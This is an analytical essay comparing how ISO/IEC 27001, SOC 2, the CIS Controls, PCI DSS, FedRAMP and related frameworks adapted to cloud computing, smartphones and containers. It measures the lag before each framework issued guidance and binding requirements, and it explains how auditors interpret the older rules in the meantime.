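ISO (2026) describes the standard as guidance on the existing controls plus some cloud-specific ones. IsecT (2026) counts four of these on top of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002. They cover shared roles, agreements with "cloud service partners" (companies that support a provider or customer), separation between virtual environments, and the detection and prevention of unauthorised cloud use. Before publication, Gary Hinson of IsecT criticised the standard for oversimplifying the relationship between provider and customer. Real arrangements can involve long chains, such as a payroll application that runs on one company's platform and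 stores its backups with another. The control on partners may answer part of Hinson's objection.

### SOC 2 and the supplier's suppliers

SOC 2 grew out of Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued in 1992 for cases where a company outsourced work that affected its accounts. If a payroll bureau calculated a manufacturer's wages, the manufacturer's auditor needed to know whether the bureau's controls worked. The bureau chose its own control objectives, and an accountant reported on them.

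Technology companies began to present SAS 70 reports as general proof of security, which the AICPA had never intended. Amazon announced one for its cloud in November 2009. A provider could set itself easy objectives and get a favourable report, and customers had no common criteria for comparing providers. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with separate products. SOC 1 kept the original purpose of supporting audits of financial statements, and SOC 2 covered security and related subjects under fixed criteria. The first SOC 2 guide, also from 2011, listed cloud computing among the services a report might cover.

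The SOC 2 criteria do not mention the cloud. SOC 2 deals with it mostly through rules for a provider's suppliers, called subservice organisations. Suppose a company sells a hospital payroll software that runs on Amazon's servers. Under the inclusive method, the payroll company's report also describes Amazon's relevant controls, and the accountant tests them. Amazon would have to cooperate and provide a written statement about its controls, which a large provider has little reason to do for one customer.

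Under the carve-out method, which is the usual choice with large cloud providers, the report leaves out Amazon's controls. It describes what Amazon does, the controls the payroll company expects Amazon to have, and how the payroll company monitors Amazon. The payroll company's accountant therefore does not test the locks on the data centre, and the hospital must look for those tests in Amazon's own SOC 2 report, which may cover different months. The payroll company's report will also list controls that its customers must operate, such as removing former employees' accounts, but neither company's accountant checks whether the hospital does so.

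### The redesigned CIS Controls

CIS organised its controls around a company network for longer. Version 7 of the CIS Controls, from March 2018, still had headings such as "Boundary Defense" and "Wireless Access Control". One of its safeguards mentioned the cloud, but only to restrict staff to authorised cloud storage and email providers. CIS had published a separate benchmark of recommended settings for Amazon's cloud in 2016, but it did not explain how to apply the Controls. The first Cloud Companion Guide for the Controls, published around 2019, explains how each item in the catalogue applies to infrastructure, platform and software services, so a company renting only software can skip items that its provider must handle.

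On 18 May 2021 CIS released version 8, which it redesigned around cloud computing, mobile devices and working from home. It grouped the safeguards by activity, rather than by who managed the devices or which part of the network the safeguards protected. CIS dropped the "Boundary Defense" control and moved its surviving safeguards to other controls. The inventory of equipment now had to include assets in cloud environments. A new control on managing service providers contained seven safeguards, starting with a list of all providers. Overall, the number of controls fell from 20 to 18 and the number of safeguards from 171 to 153.

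This was the most thorough rewrite in any of the four frameworks, and perhaps the easiest to carry out. CIS did not need national standards bodies to vote on it, and it had no transition to plan for certified organisations because it issues no certificates.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix and FedRAMP

The Cloud Security Alliance, launched in 2009, published its Cloud Controls Matrix in April 2010, six months before PCI DSS 2.0. The matrix is a spreadsheet of controls written for cloud services. Its columns show whether each control concerns the provider or the customer and which parts of ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS and other frameworks it matches. Version 4, from 2021, has 197 controls.

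The Alliance could move quickly because nobody had to comply with its matrix, but this also limited what the matrix could prove. In 2011 the Alliance opened a public registry where providers could post their answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. Buyers had to trust these self-assessments. The Alliance later let outside auditors examine the matrix's controls alongside an ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report, which added the cloud controls missing from those older frameworks while using their existing auditors.

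The US government took a different approach. Its agencies had each been assessing the same cloud providers separately. On 8 December 2011 the White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), under which an accredited outside assessor examines a provider once and agencies reuse the results. The programme began operating in June 2012. It started quickly partly because its designers selected controls from NIST's existing catalogue for federal systems, SP 800-53, and added parameters and guidance for the cloud instead of writing a new catalogue.

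Agencies had until June 2014 to bring the cloud services they already used into FedRAMP. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme when they approved cloud services.

### Cloud lags from August 2006

The table counts from the launch of EC2 on 25 August 2006, to the nearest month where the dates allow.

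| Framework | Guidance lag | Requirement lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 4 years 10 months (supplement of June 2011) | 15 years 7 months (version 4.0) | 17 years 7 months (end of March 2024) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 7 years 11 months (ISO/IEC 27018) | 16 years 2 months (control 5.23) | 19 years 2 months (end of October 2025) |
| SOC 2 | About 5 years (guide of 2011) | No cloud wording in the criteria | None |
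| CIS Controls | About 13 years (companion guide) | 11 years 7 months (one safeguard in version 7); 14 years 9 months (version 8) | None, as CIS sets no date for adopting a version |

EC2 remained a trial service until October 2008, and a cautious company might have waited until then to use it. Counting from that date would shorten every figure by two years and two months and leave the order unchanged. Measured from the table's start date, the Cloud Controls Matrix came after 3 years 8 months, and FedRAMP's deadline for existing services came after 7 years 9 months.

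The requirement lag for PCI DSS is long because it is measured until the requirements used the word "cloud". Virtual machines entered the standard's scope after only 4 years 2 months, and the duty to record who manages which requirement came about three years later. An assessor examining a cloud service in 2015 therefore had binding requirements to apply and two supplements on how to interpret them. The ISO figure is also somewhat inflated, because the general controls on suppliers already applied. But customers had less to rely on, since a supplier's certificate might have covered the cloud thoroughly or barely at all, depending on the supplier's own risk assessment.

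SOC 2 became a standard request from American buyers of cloud software even though its criteria never mentioned cloud computing, so the lag in its requirements is a poor guide to its usefulness. Those buyers still had to read the system description to find out which parts of the cloud the accountant had left out of the examination.

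## Mobile devices in the control catalogues

None of the four frameworks had wording for cloud computing when it arrived, but ISO and IEC had already written about mobile phones. When Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, the ISO and IEC guide to security controls had contained a control on mobile computing for at least two years. On 1 July, ISO and IEC published a correction that changed only the guide's number, from ISO/IEC 17799 to ISO/IEC 27002.

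The lags below are measured from the iPhone's launch because using a personal phone for work became common only after that. Many companies had already given their staff BlackBerry smartphones, but the companies owned those phones and managed them from a central server.

### What smartphones changed

A company that issues laptops chooses the software on them and usually decides how they connect to its network. It has much less control over an employee's own phone. NCSC New Zealand's *Mobile device management* warns that outside networks lack the employer's web filters and monitoring, and that staff who use their own devices decide what to install and have to keep the software up to date. The British government's *BYOD Guidance* ("bring your own device") notes that a personal phone may lack the encrypted connection a company sets up on its own machines, so the work app has to encrypt the data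 itself.

After Apple's App Store opened in July 2008, an employee could install a new program in seconds without asking the IT department. Lost devices also became more awkward for employers to deal with, because erasing a personal phone may destroy someone's family photographs, whereas erasing a company laptop affects only the company.

Shopkeepers then began taking card payments on their own phones. In eWeek's *PCI Security Standards Council Issues Guidance for Mobile Payment Industry*, Nicholas Percoco of the security company Trustwave described consumer devices taking over work that hardened payment terminals had always done.

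### Three editions of ISO's control

The table compares the control and its guidance in ISO/IEC's *Code of practice for information security management* (2005), its *Code of practice for information security controls* (2013) and the 2022 edition. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2022 edition unchanged as *Information Security Controls* (2022).

| Edition | Control | Guidance on the device | Guidance on personal ownership |
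|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Have a formal policy and suitable measures against the risks of mobile computing | Physical protection, access controls, encryption, backups, virus protection | None in this control; some under teleworking |
| 2013 | Have a policy and supporting measures to manage the risks of mobile devices | Adds registration, limits on installing software, patching, remote locking and erasure | Separate private from business use; give access only after the user signs an agreement that allows remote erasure |
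| 2022 | Protect information on, or accessible through, "user endpoint devices" | Adds analysis of user behaviour, partitions on the device, enforcement by automated tools where possible | Adds software licences, ownership of work created on the device, and legal limits on inspecting it |

The 2005 guidance listed mobile phones alongside laptops, palmtops and smart cards, but its mobile control did not address ownership. It covered privately owned equipment only under teleworking, which it defined as working from a fixed location outside the organisation. Employers therefore had advice on who owned the work on an employee's home computer and whether the law allowed them to inspect it, but no such advice for the employee's own phone when used on a train. ISO and IEC closed this gap in October 2013, more than six years after the iPhone's launch.

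The ISO/IEC 27001 text that auditors assess against is much shorter. The 2013 requirement, in Cloudaware's *A.6.2.1 Mobile device policy*, is one sentence calling for a policy and supporting measures. The 2022 version, in O'Reilly's *8.1 User end point devices (ISO/IEC 27001, A.8.1)*, is also one sentence and covers desktop computers as well as phones, but neither version mentions who owns the device.

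Suppose that in 2010 an auditor found a sales manager reading customers' emails on her own iPhone. The auditor could ask for the mobile policy, check whether the company's risk assessment covered such phones, and test whether the measures in the policy worked. If the company had no policy, the auditor could record a nonconformity. But the control did not specify whether the company had to ban personal phones, encrypt them or be able to erase them. A company could pass whether it banned personal phones or accepted any phone with a four-digit passcode.

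The 2013 guidance allowed auditors to ask more specific questions, because they and the company could both refer to a well-known list of measures. A company that had decided against remote erasure would now have to explain why, though it could still leave the measure out if its risk assessment supported the decision. The early control therefore made companies consider phones from the start, but, as with the cloud, a customer could not tell from the certificate how well they were protected.

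### NIST and CIS

NIST's catalogue for federal systems, SP 800-53, also had general wording early. Its first edition, published in February 2005, included one control on portable and mobile systems and another restricting the use of personally owned systems for government work. An agency that let staff read official email on their own iPhones in 2007 already had a rule to apply, although that rule was probably written with home computers in mind.

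NIST's detailed guidance, SP 800-124, followed in October 2008, 16 months after the iPhone's launch. The first edition's title, *Guidelines on Cell Phone and PDA Security*, shows how quickly such documents age, since the PDA (a pocket organiser) was already disappearing. In June 2013 NIST rewrote the guide around software for centrally managing both company and personal phones. It advised organisations to treat every mobile device as untrusted unless they had secured it and kept monitoring it. The second revision took until May 2023 and added more on vetting apps and on tools that detect attacks on phones. NIST had also published two guides on teleworking and personal devices in July 2016. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, lists both in its security manual.

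CIS published a mobile companion guide in October 2015, with version 6 of its Controls. In that version, CIS also told organisations to include mobile phones in their inventories. It wrote new mobile guides for versions 7 and 8.

Version 8 of the CIS Controls, released in 2021, has the most specific mobile requirements of any general catalogue. A phone must lock after no more than ten failed login attempts. The organisation must be able to remotely erase its data from portable devices it owns. Organisations in the most demanding implementation group must also keep work and personal data in separate workspaces on phones that support this. An assessor can test all of these requirements in a few minutes. But the erasure requirement doesn't cover personal phones, so for those ISO's guidance, which includes a signed agreement, goes further.

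### PCI's refusal to approve payment apps

PCI DSS also had a relevant rule before the iPhone. Version 1.1, from September 2006, required personal firewall software on any "mobile and employee-owned computers" that connected directly to the internet and were used to access the company's network. The rule made sense for laptops, but Apple offered no way to install a firewall on the early iPhones. An assessor who counted a phone as a computer would have had to fail the company or accept a compensating control. The PCI Security Standards Council did not allow "equivalent functionality" instead until version 3.2, in 2016.

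Taking payments on a phone posed a harder problem. The PCI Security Standards Council ran a separate standard for payment software, the Payment Application Data Security Standard (PA-DSS), and listed the products that passed. In November 2010 the Council announced that it would list a mobile payment app for merchants only if it met every requirement as written (PCI Security Standards Council, 2010). Two months later it added the condition that the phone itself had to support the merchant's compliance with PCI DSS.

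In June 2011 the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) agreed to consider apps for approved payment terminals and apps sold with a device built only to take payments. It would not evaluate apps for ordinary phones and tablets until it had suitable guidance or standards, and planned to produce guidance by the end of the year. It published a fact sheet for merchants in May 2012 and guidelines for developers that September.

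The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Mobile Payment Acceptance Security Guidelines for Developers* (2012) did not guarantee that an app following them would pass under PA-DSS. They advised developers to prevent customers from typing a PIN into the phone. They also counted the phone as part of the environment that handles card data, so all of PCI DSS applied to it. Merchants could avoid this by attaching an approved card reader that encrypted the data before it reached the phone. The phone then only passed on data it could not read, and the merchant no longer had to prove that the phone was secure.

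The Council published guidelines for merchants in February 2013 and was still revising them in September 2017. For more than seven years after its first statement, the Council had no standard under which a supplier could get approval for PIN entry on an ordinary phone.

### Testing a product on a phone nobody can vouch for

A conventional payment terminal is a sealed device that protects the PIN with its own hardware. A laboratory can examine one model and expect every copy to behave the same way. A shopkeeper's phone might be any of thousands of combinations of model and operating system, and it also runs other apps and perhaps malware. In ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC unveils PIN-on-glass security standard* (2018), Troy Leach, the Council's chief technology officer, explained that its existing PIN standards required hardware protection. An app on an ordinary phone could not meet them, however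 well written, so the Council needed a new standard.

It wrote three, all using the abbreviation COTS, for "commercial off-the-shelf" devices.

| Standard | Published | What the ordinary phone may do |
|---|---|---|
| SPoC (Software-based PIN Entry on COTS) | 24 January 2018 | Take the PIN, while a separate reader handles the card |
| CPoC (Contactless Payments on COTS) | 4 December 2019 | Read a contactless card with its built-in antenna, but not take a PIN |
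| MPoC (Mobile Payments on COTS) | 16 November 2022 | Read the card and take the PIN |

The first two standards limited the damage from a compromised phone by keeping card reading and PIN entry apart. All three also rely on checking the phone remotely, which the PCI Security Standards Council calls "attestation". (An accountant's attestation, such as a SOC 2 report, is unrelated.) The Council's *Contactless Payments on COTS (CPoC) Security and Test Requirements* (2019) describes the mechanism. The supplier defines a baseline, a set of measurable facts about the phone and its operating system. Software on the phone reports the phone's current state to the supplier's servers, which compare it with the baseline. If the phone has changed in a way that threatens security, the supplier can stop it from taking payments.

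Keysight's *PCI MPoC Certification Services*, a sales page from a testing company, says that product evaluations often have problems with this monitoring. That is plausible, because the supplier has to detect tampering from reports sent by software on a phone the attacker may control.

A PCI DSS assessor examines how an organisation handles card data, whereas an MPoC laboratory examines a supplier's product. Under CPoC, whose approach MPoC builds on, the laboratory reviews source code, checks the encryption keys and random numbers, tests how well the app resists reverse engineering, and estimates what an attack would cost. It does not have to visit the shops that will use the app. The PCI Security Standards Council lists products that pass, and its *Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC)* lets the card brands decide who must use one.

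MPoC also lets a supplier get separate approval for payment software, a monitoring service or a complete solution, and build a solution from parts that others have already had approved. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI Mobile Payments on COTS*, 37 companies sent about 900 comments during two consultations in 2022, and the comments changed both the requirements and how laboratories assess them.

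The Council had tested products before, including terminals and payment software, but now the tested product had to run on a device the laboratory might never have seen, so the supplier had to keep checking phones after the laboratory had finished. This arrangement suits small shops, since a market trader cannot assess a phone's operating system but can choose an app from a list. The listing doesn't show whether the trader shares the phone's passcode with staff. Applus+ Laboratories' *PCI MPoC Ecosystem, Stakeholders and Updates* explains that PCI DSS operates independently of MPoC, so a merchant with a listed app still has duties under PCI DSS.

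Product standards need interpretation too. In November 2025, three years after publishing MPoC, the Council issued guidance to help laboratories and suppliers interpret it consistently (Malone, *PCI SSC Publishes Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC) Guidance Document*, 2025). The Council has since begun to retire the two older standards. It stopped accepting new products for them after 31 October 2026, but existing listings remain valid until they expire (PCI Security Standards Council, *Announcement of Sunset Periods for the PCI SPoC and PCI CPoC Standards*, 2026).

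### Mobile lags from June 2007

The table counts from 29 June 2007, to the nearest month. A minus sign means that the wording came first.

| Framework and subject | Guidance lag | Requirement lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, mobile devices in general | Minus 2 years | Minus 1 year 8 months (ISO/IEC 27001 of October 2005) | None, as auditors were already using the control |
| ISO, personally owned phones | 6 years 3 months | No wording in the assessed text | None |
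| PCI, card payments on ordinary phones | 4 years 11 months (fact sheet) | 10 years 7 months (SPoC) | No common date, as card brands decide |
| CIS, mobile phones | 8 years 4 months | At most 8 years 4 months (version 6) | None, as CIS sets no date |
| SOC 2, mobile phones | At most 9 years 10 months (points of focus of 2017) | No wording in the criteria | None |

The PCI figures overstate the lag because they count from 2007, when hardly anyone took card payments on an iPhone. Square, an American payments company, released its card reader for phones in 2010. The first guidance came about two years after that, and SPoC about eight.

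A more basic problem with the measure is that the lag depends on how the technology is described. In ISO's two rows, the lag is negative for "mobile devices" and still growing for "personally owned phones", although both rows describe the same standard and often the same phone. The PCI firewall rule raises the same problem. If a smartphone counts as a "mobile computer", PCI DSS had a binding requirement nine months before the iPhone went on sale, but an iPhone could not meet it.

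## Containers in the control catalogues

Several controls were as hard to apply literally to containers as the PCI firewall rule had been to an early iPhone. The catalogues are written for servers that run for months or years, but a container may run for minutes.

In March 2013 a small hosting company called dotCloud (later renamed Docker) released Docker, a free tool for packaging and running containers. The PCI Security Standards Council's container guidance traces the idea to a command in version 7 of Unix, from 1979. But Docker brought containers to ordinary software companies, so the lags below are counted from its release.

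### Images, containers and orchestrators

A developer builds an image, a read-only template that holds a program and the other software it needs, and stores it in a registry. Starting the image produces a container, and one image can produce hundreds of identical containers.

A virtual machine has its own operating system, including a kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and what other programs may do. Containers on the same host normally share the host's kernel, so they can start in seconds, while a virtual machine may take minutes, but containers are less strongly separated from one another. The kernel restricts what each container can access and how much memory it can use, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape from one container and reach the host and every other container on it.

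Companies with many containers use an orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, which Google introduced in 2014. A shop might configure Kubernetes to keep five copies of its checkout program running. Kubernetes spreads them over a cluster of machines called nodes, replaces any that crash, and adds more when traffic grows. The shop might have 200 containers on a busy afternoon and five by midnight.

### Inventories

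Requirement 12.5.1 of PCI DSS calls for a current inventory of every system component in scope, with its function. A list of individual containers would go out of date almost immediately. The inventory is meant to keep companies from forgetting about machines, which they then tend to leave unsecured, and a list of images does this better. In its notes on the requirement, the PCI Security Standards Council now advises companies to include "containers or images that may be instantiated".

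An assessor may need to know what was running on a given day. In its 2018 cloud guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests logging every automatic creation and destruction of a component, then comparing the log with a snapshot of what is running now. A container that someone started by hand should appear in the snapshot but not in the log.

### One primary function per server

Until version 4.0, the PCI rule allowed only one primary function per server or "virtual system component", according to Cloudaware's *Implement only one primary function per server*. The rule had once been unclear for virtual machines, and it was unclear again for containers.

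A company that runs a web container and a database container on one host fails if the host counts as the "server", but passes if each container counts as a "virtual system component", even though the containers share a kernel. An article on InApps, written within a year of PCI DSS 3.2's release in April 2016, called this rule perhaps the most container-specific problem in the standard.

The rule is meant to stop a weakly protected function from endangering a better protected one. A company can do this by keeping the web and database containers on separate hosts. In the same article, John Morello of Twistlock, which sold container security software, describes labelling containers so that a host reserved for data will not run a web container.

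In version 4.0 the Council rewrote the rule as requirement 2.2.3. Functions that need different levels of security may now share a component if the company isolates them or protects them all to the highest level any of them needs. The assessor still has to decide whether a container's isolation is good enough, and the Council's view of that has changed. In 2018 it said container isolation was similar to that of virtual machines, although it told customers to verify this and to use separate clusters if they could not. By 2022 it considered containers more likely than virtual machines to affect one another, and considered ordinary container isolation unsuitable for higher-risk applications.

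### Patching

PCI DSS gives companies one month to install patches for critical vulnerabilities. On a conventional server, an administrator installs the patch and the server's records show when. A patch installed in a running container disappears when the orchestrator eventually replaces the container with a fresh copy of the old image, so engineers patch the image and replace the containers. An assessor who looks for patch records inside a container will find none, even if the company replaces every container daily.

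Since the purpose is to remove known flaws before attackers use them, better evidence is the date the image was rebuilt and the date the last container from the old image stopped. A patched image in a registry proves little about what is running. Microsoft advises customers to refer to images by a unique ID instead of a tag such as "latest", which can later point to a different image. The ID lets a company match scan results to running containers.

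The nodes still need conventional patches because the containers rely on the nodes' kernels. In *PCI Kubernetes Section10 Patching* (2022), the security specialist Rory McCune adds that a kernel patch normally takes effect only after a reboot. An assessor should therefore check both when the patch was installed and when each node last restarted.

### Scans and malware protection

PCI DSS requires internal vulnerability scans at least every three months and checks for altered files at least weekly. Both will usually miss a container that runs for two hours. A company could run every scan on time and examine only the containers running at those times.

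The purpose is to find known flaws and unauthorised changes. Companies can scan each image before storing it and keep rescanning it in the registry, because researchers may discover a flaw after the first scan. To catch tampering in a running container, the Council recommends tools that detect new programs and altered files. Its 2018 guidelines also recommend read-only containers where the application allows them.

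Traditional antivirus software poses a similar problem, because containers are meant to be small and disposable, and each would need its own copy, kept up to date. A tool on the host can monitor the containers' behaviour instead. In version 4.0 of its Data Security Standard, the PCI Security Standards Council added continuous behavioural analysis as an alternative to periodic malware scans, which makes host-based monitoring easier to justify to an assessor.

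The Council's advice on sampling is harder to apply. In 2018 it suggested that companies with short-lived containers consider checking a sample of running containers from every image in scope. But PCI DSS 4.0.1, which lets assessors sample, forbids a company to apply requirements to only a sample of its systems. For example, a company can't limit its quarterly vulnerability scans to a sample. It could argue that scanning an image covers every container made from it because the containers are identical, but this fails if someone has changed one of them since it started.

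### Technical guides before audit guidance

CIS published its first benchmark for Docker in April 2015. A CIS benchmark is a list of recommended settings for one product, with a way to check each. The Docker benchmark recommends against running "privileged" containers, which have almost unrestricted access to the host. CIS published a benchmark for Kubernetes in 2017.

NIST also worked quickly, posting a first draft of its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190) on 10 April 2017 and the final version on 25 September (NIST, 2017). The guide covers risks in images, registries, orchestrators, containers and host operating systems. Its title page lists Morello, of Twistlock, as one of three authors (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017). NIST therefore gained practical knowledge, but from a company that sold products to solve the problems the guide describes.

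The PCI Council's 2018 passage on containers filled about two pages of an appendix, and vendors offered more guidance. Twistlock's guide to containers and PCI largely explained how to comply using Twistlock's software. The assessment firm Coalfire wrote a longer guide for Red Hat, *Red Hat OpenShift Container Platform Architecture Design Guide for PCI DSS v3.2.1*. Red Hat (2021) was still telling customers that PCI DSS did not specifically mention containers and that organisations were wary of using them in payment systems. Red Hat sold a container platform, so it had reason to portray that caution as excessive.

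FedRAMP issued binding rules on containers for its cloud providers in March 2021. Providers must scan images before using them, and may only run containers from images scanned within the past 30 days. Their inventories identify each image rather than each container. These rules directly address two of the problems above, inventories and periodic scans.

### The PCI Council's sixteen areas

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Announces 2021 Special Interest Group Election Results* reports that member organisations chose container orchestration as the topic of a special interest group due to start work in February 2021. Malone (2022) announced the result of the group's work in *New Information Supplement* on 9 September 2022, nine years after Docker's release. Weisz and Bartels list the questions that had prompted the work, including "What are containers?"

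The guidance lists 42 threats in sixteen areas, with at least one recommended practice for each. It marks which practices suit each of four situations: general use, software development, containers that handle card data, and clusters that mix systems with different security needs.

| Area | Example of a recommended practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Authentication | Tie every user's login to a named person |
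| 2. Authorisation | Give users and services only the access they need |
| 3. Workload security | Keep containers away from the host's resources |
| 4. Network security | Block traffic unless an application needs it |
| 5. Digital certificates | Avoid certificate logins that nobody can revoke |
| 6. Secrets management | Keep passwords and keys in a dedicated encrypted system |
| 7. Orchestrator auditing | Log and monitor access to the orchestrator |
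| 8. Container monitoring | Store logs centrally, so they outlive the container |
| 9. Runtime security | Consider stronger isolation for high-risk containers |
| 10. Patching | Rescan, patch and redeploy images |
| 11. Resource management | Limit what each container can consume |
| 12. Image building | Start from small, trusted, up-to-date images |
| 13. Registry | Restrict who can replace an image |
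| 14. Version management | Track changes to configuration files |
| 15. Configuration management | Test settings before using them |
| 16. Segmentation | Put higher-security systems on their own clusters where practical |

In entry 1.3, under authentication, the Council recommends that every credential be revocable, so that a company can cancel an administrator's digital certificate if a thief copies it. Kubernetes accepts certificates for logins but cannot revoke them individually. McCune, who blogs as raesene, explains that a company would have to reissue every certificate in the cluster. In *PCI Kubernetes Section1 Authentication* (2022), he notes that practitioners generally consider the built-in login options unsuitable for production. An assessor should therefore expect to see a separate login system, and a cluster with only the built-in options would not satisfy the entry.

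Entry 3.1, under workload security, covers escapes from a container to its host. The Council recommends preventing access to the host by default, allowing only what a container needs, and avoiding privileged mode. According to McCune, without extra controls, anyone who can start a container in a Kubernetes cluster can easily take full control of the node it runs on. He advises reviewers to check that the company has a working mechanism that rejects dangerous containers, and that its rules match the Kubernetes project's published security standards. But some system containers, such as those that manage the network, need access to the host, so the reviewer has to judge the exceptions one by one.

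### Why Kubernetes is hard to assess

Vendors package Kubernetes in different ways, and a check that works on one distribution may fail on another. In his notes on configuration, McCune explains that CIS wrote its general Kubernetes benchmark for clusters built with kubeadm, the project's own installation tool. On other distributions, the assessor may have to change the details of the checks. By December 2022 CIS had separate benchmarks for six distributions, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but others had none. Its Docker benchmark was designed for Docker running alone, so some items did not apply inside a Kubernetes cluster. CIS had no benchmark for containerd or CRI-O, two alternatives to Docker.

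Kubernetes also changes faster than an assessor's checklist. Its developers supported each version for only about a year. Shortly before the PCI Security Standards Council published its container guidance, they removed Pod Security Policy, a built-in feature for restricting dangerous containers. The Council had avoided naming products, so its recommendation still applied, but assessors had to learn which of several replacements a company was using and whether it worked.

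The Council recommended that companies running Windows containers use Hyper-V, Microsoft's stronger form of isolation. McCune pointed out that Kubernetes did not support it at the time, so companies running Windows containers on Kubernetes could not follow the recommendation.

### Containers in the assessed texts

PCI DSS 4.0.1 lists running containers, images and orchestration tools among the systems in scope, so a company cannot argue that the standard overlooks them. The word "container" also appears in the explanatory notes beside the requirements on inventories, secure settings and primary functions, but not in the requirements themselves.

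ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the Trust Services Criteria behind SOC 2 cover containers only through general requirements. Control 8.9 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to manage the configurations of its hardware, software, services and networks. Criterion CC7.1 of SOC 2 requires procedures for detecting configuration changes that introduce vulnerabilities. An auditor can test a Kubernetes cluster against either, but needs outside guidance to know what a secure cluster looks like.

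The CIS Controls are more specific in one place. Under Safeguard 16.7 of version 8, organisations should use industry-recommended templates for secure settings, including for "cloud containers".

### Container lags from March 2013

| Text | Time since Docker's release | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIS Docker benchmark (April 2015) | 2 years 1 month | Voluntary settings for one product |
| NIST SP 800-190 (September 2017) | 4 years 6 months | Voluntary advice |
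| PCI cloud guidelines (April 2018) | 5 years 1 month | Ends PCI's guidance lag |
| FedRAMP scanning rules (March 2021) | 8 years | Binding on cloud providers in the programme |
| CIS Controls version 8 (May 2021) | 8 years 2 months | Ends CIS's requirement lag |
| PCI DSS 4.0 (March 2022) | 9 years | Ends PCI's requirement lag |
| PCI container guidance (September 2022) | 9 years 6 months | Fuller advice, still not binding |
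| PCI DSS 4.0 becomes compulsory (end of March 2024) | 11 years | Ends PCI's enforcement lag |

Every figure would be 15 months shorter if counted from June 2014, when Docker's developers declared it ready for production. PCI's guidance lag also depends on whether two pages in an appendix count as guidance. If they do not, the lag is nine and a half years, and the Council brought containers into scope six months before it published guidance on securing them.

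The benchmarks came first partly because they are easier to write. CIS could gather people who knew Docker, agree on safe settings and publish them without obliging anyone to comply. When Docker changed, CIS could issue another version. The PCI Council had to write advice that would suit every orchestrator and make sense to banks, shops and assessors, and the card brands had to approve it.

Demand for audit guidance also came later. Engineers needed safe settings as soon as they installed Docker, but assessors needed guidance only once companies used containers for card data. In the InApps article, the consultant Avi Deitcher said he had seen "absolutely zero people" comfortable relying on containers alone to separate sensitive systems from others. Morello said few companies were yet running databases in containers.

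Assessors could also use the benchmarks before PCI DSS mentioned containers. The standard already required secure settings consistent with industry-accepted guidance, and named CIS as a source. From 2015 an assessor could therefore ask why a company's Docker settings departed from the CIS benchmark. But the benchmark did not settle whether a container counted as a server, or what a quarterly scan should cover when everything on the network was less than a day old.

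## What auditors do without specific rules, and what a passed audit shows

An assessor who found card data in a company's containers in 2015 had to use the edition of PCI DSS then in force and record each requirement as in place or not in place, even though the wording was meant for servers. Auditors have several ways to apply existing requirements to new technology, and frameworks differ in which ones they allow.

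### Purpose, self-chosen controls and scope

When no specific rule applies, the simplest approach is to interpret a requirement by its purpose, as an assessor does when accepting a list of container images instead of a list of containers. PCI DSS states a purpose beside each requirement, but the PCI Security Standards Council treats these statements as guidance that doesn't replace or extend the requirement. The assessor can therefore use the purpose to decide what counts as an inventory, but not to excuse a missed quarterly scan.

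SOC 2 needs less reinterpretation to fit new technology because the organisation writes its own controls. A company that runs its product in containers might write that an automated tool blocks any image with a known critical flaw. The accountant first judges whether this control would satisfy the relevant criterion if it worked. For a Type 2 report, the accountant then checks whether the tool scanned a sample of releases. One accountant may accept scanning before release, while another may also expect the company to monitor running containers, but the customer can at least see in the report what the accountant accepted. Accountants can examine a chatbot in the same way.

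Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company records which controls it chose, why it chose them, and whether it has implemented them in a statement of applicability. It can add controls from other sources, such as NIST's container guide, or write its own. But a company that never considered the risks of containers could produce a statement that looked just as complete. The auditor would have to judge whether a competent risk assessment would have found those risks, and therefore whether the omission is a nonconformity. The certificate identifies the version of the statement, so a customer can ask to see that version.

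A company can also leave the new system out of scope. This is reasonable for an experiment with no real data, but it is the easiest way to avoid an awkward question. PCI DSS allows it only if the system cannot affect the security of card data, and two assessors may disagree about whether a cluster that shares an administrator with the payment systems meets that condition. Under the standard, companies should treat any network outside the assessment as untrusted, because nobody has verified its controls.

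### One requirement, two routes

PCI DSS has two formal routes for organisations that do not meet a requirement as written. Lauren Holloway, who directs data security standards at PCI SSC, explains in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* that compensating controls are for organisations that cannot meet the requirement because of a documented technical or business constraint. The customized approach is for those that could meet it but choose another method. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* notes that new technologies often do not fit the traditional way of assessing compliance.

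Requirement 11.5.2, for example, calls for a tool that alerts staff to unauthorised changes to critical files and compares those files at least weekly. Suppose a shop's checkout program runs in containers that last two hours. A supplier provides the program as a finished image, and the supplier's contract forbids the shop from installing anything in the image, including a file-checking tool.

This shop could propose compensating controls. It could make the containers read-only, refuse to start any image without the supplier's digital signature, and monitor the host for unexpected programs. On the Council's worksheet it would describe:

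- the constraint, which is the supplier's contract
- the substitute controls
- the objective of the original requirement, and the one the substitutes meet
- any added risk, such as an attacker who alters the program in memory and never touches a file
- how it tested the substitutes
- how it will maintain them

The assessor must then decide whether the substitutes match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and protect the shop about as well. The substitutes must also go beyond what PCI DSS already requires of those systems, so the shop can't offer its existing password rules as compensation. The shop also can't use a compensating control to make up for a check it missed two quarters ago. The assessor reviews the arrangement every year.

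A second shop wrote its own checkout program and could install a file-checking tool, but it would rather rely on read-only containers and signed images. Since nothing prevents it from meeting the requirement, it cannot use a compensating control. Under the customized approach, the weekly comparison no longer applies, but the shop still has to meet the requirement's objective, which is that no unauthorised person can change a critical file without triggering an alert.

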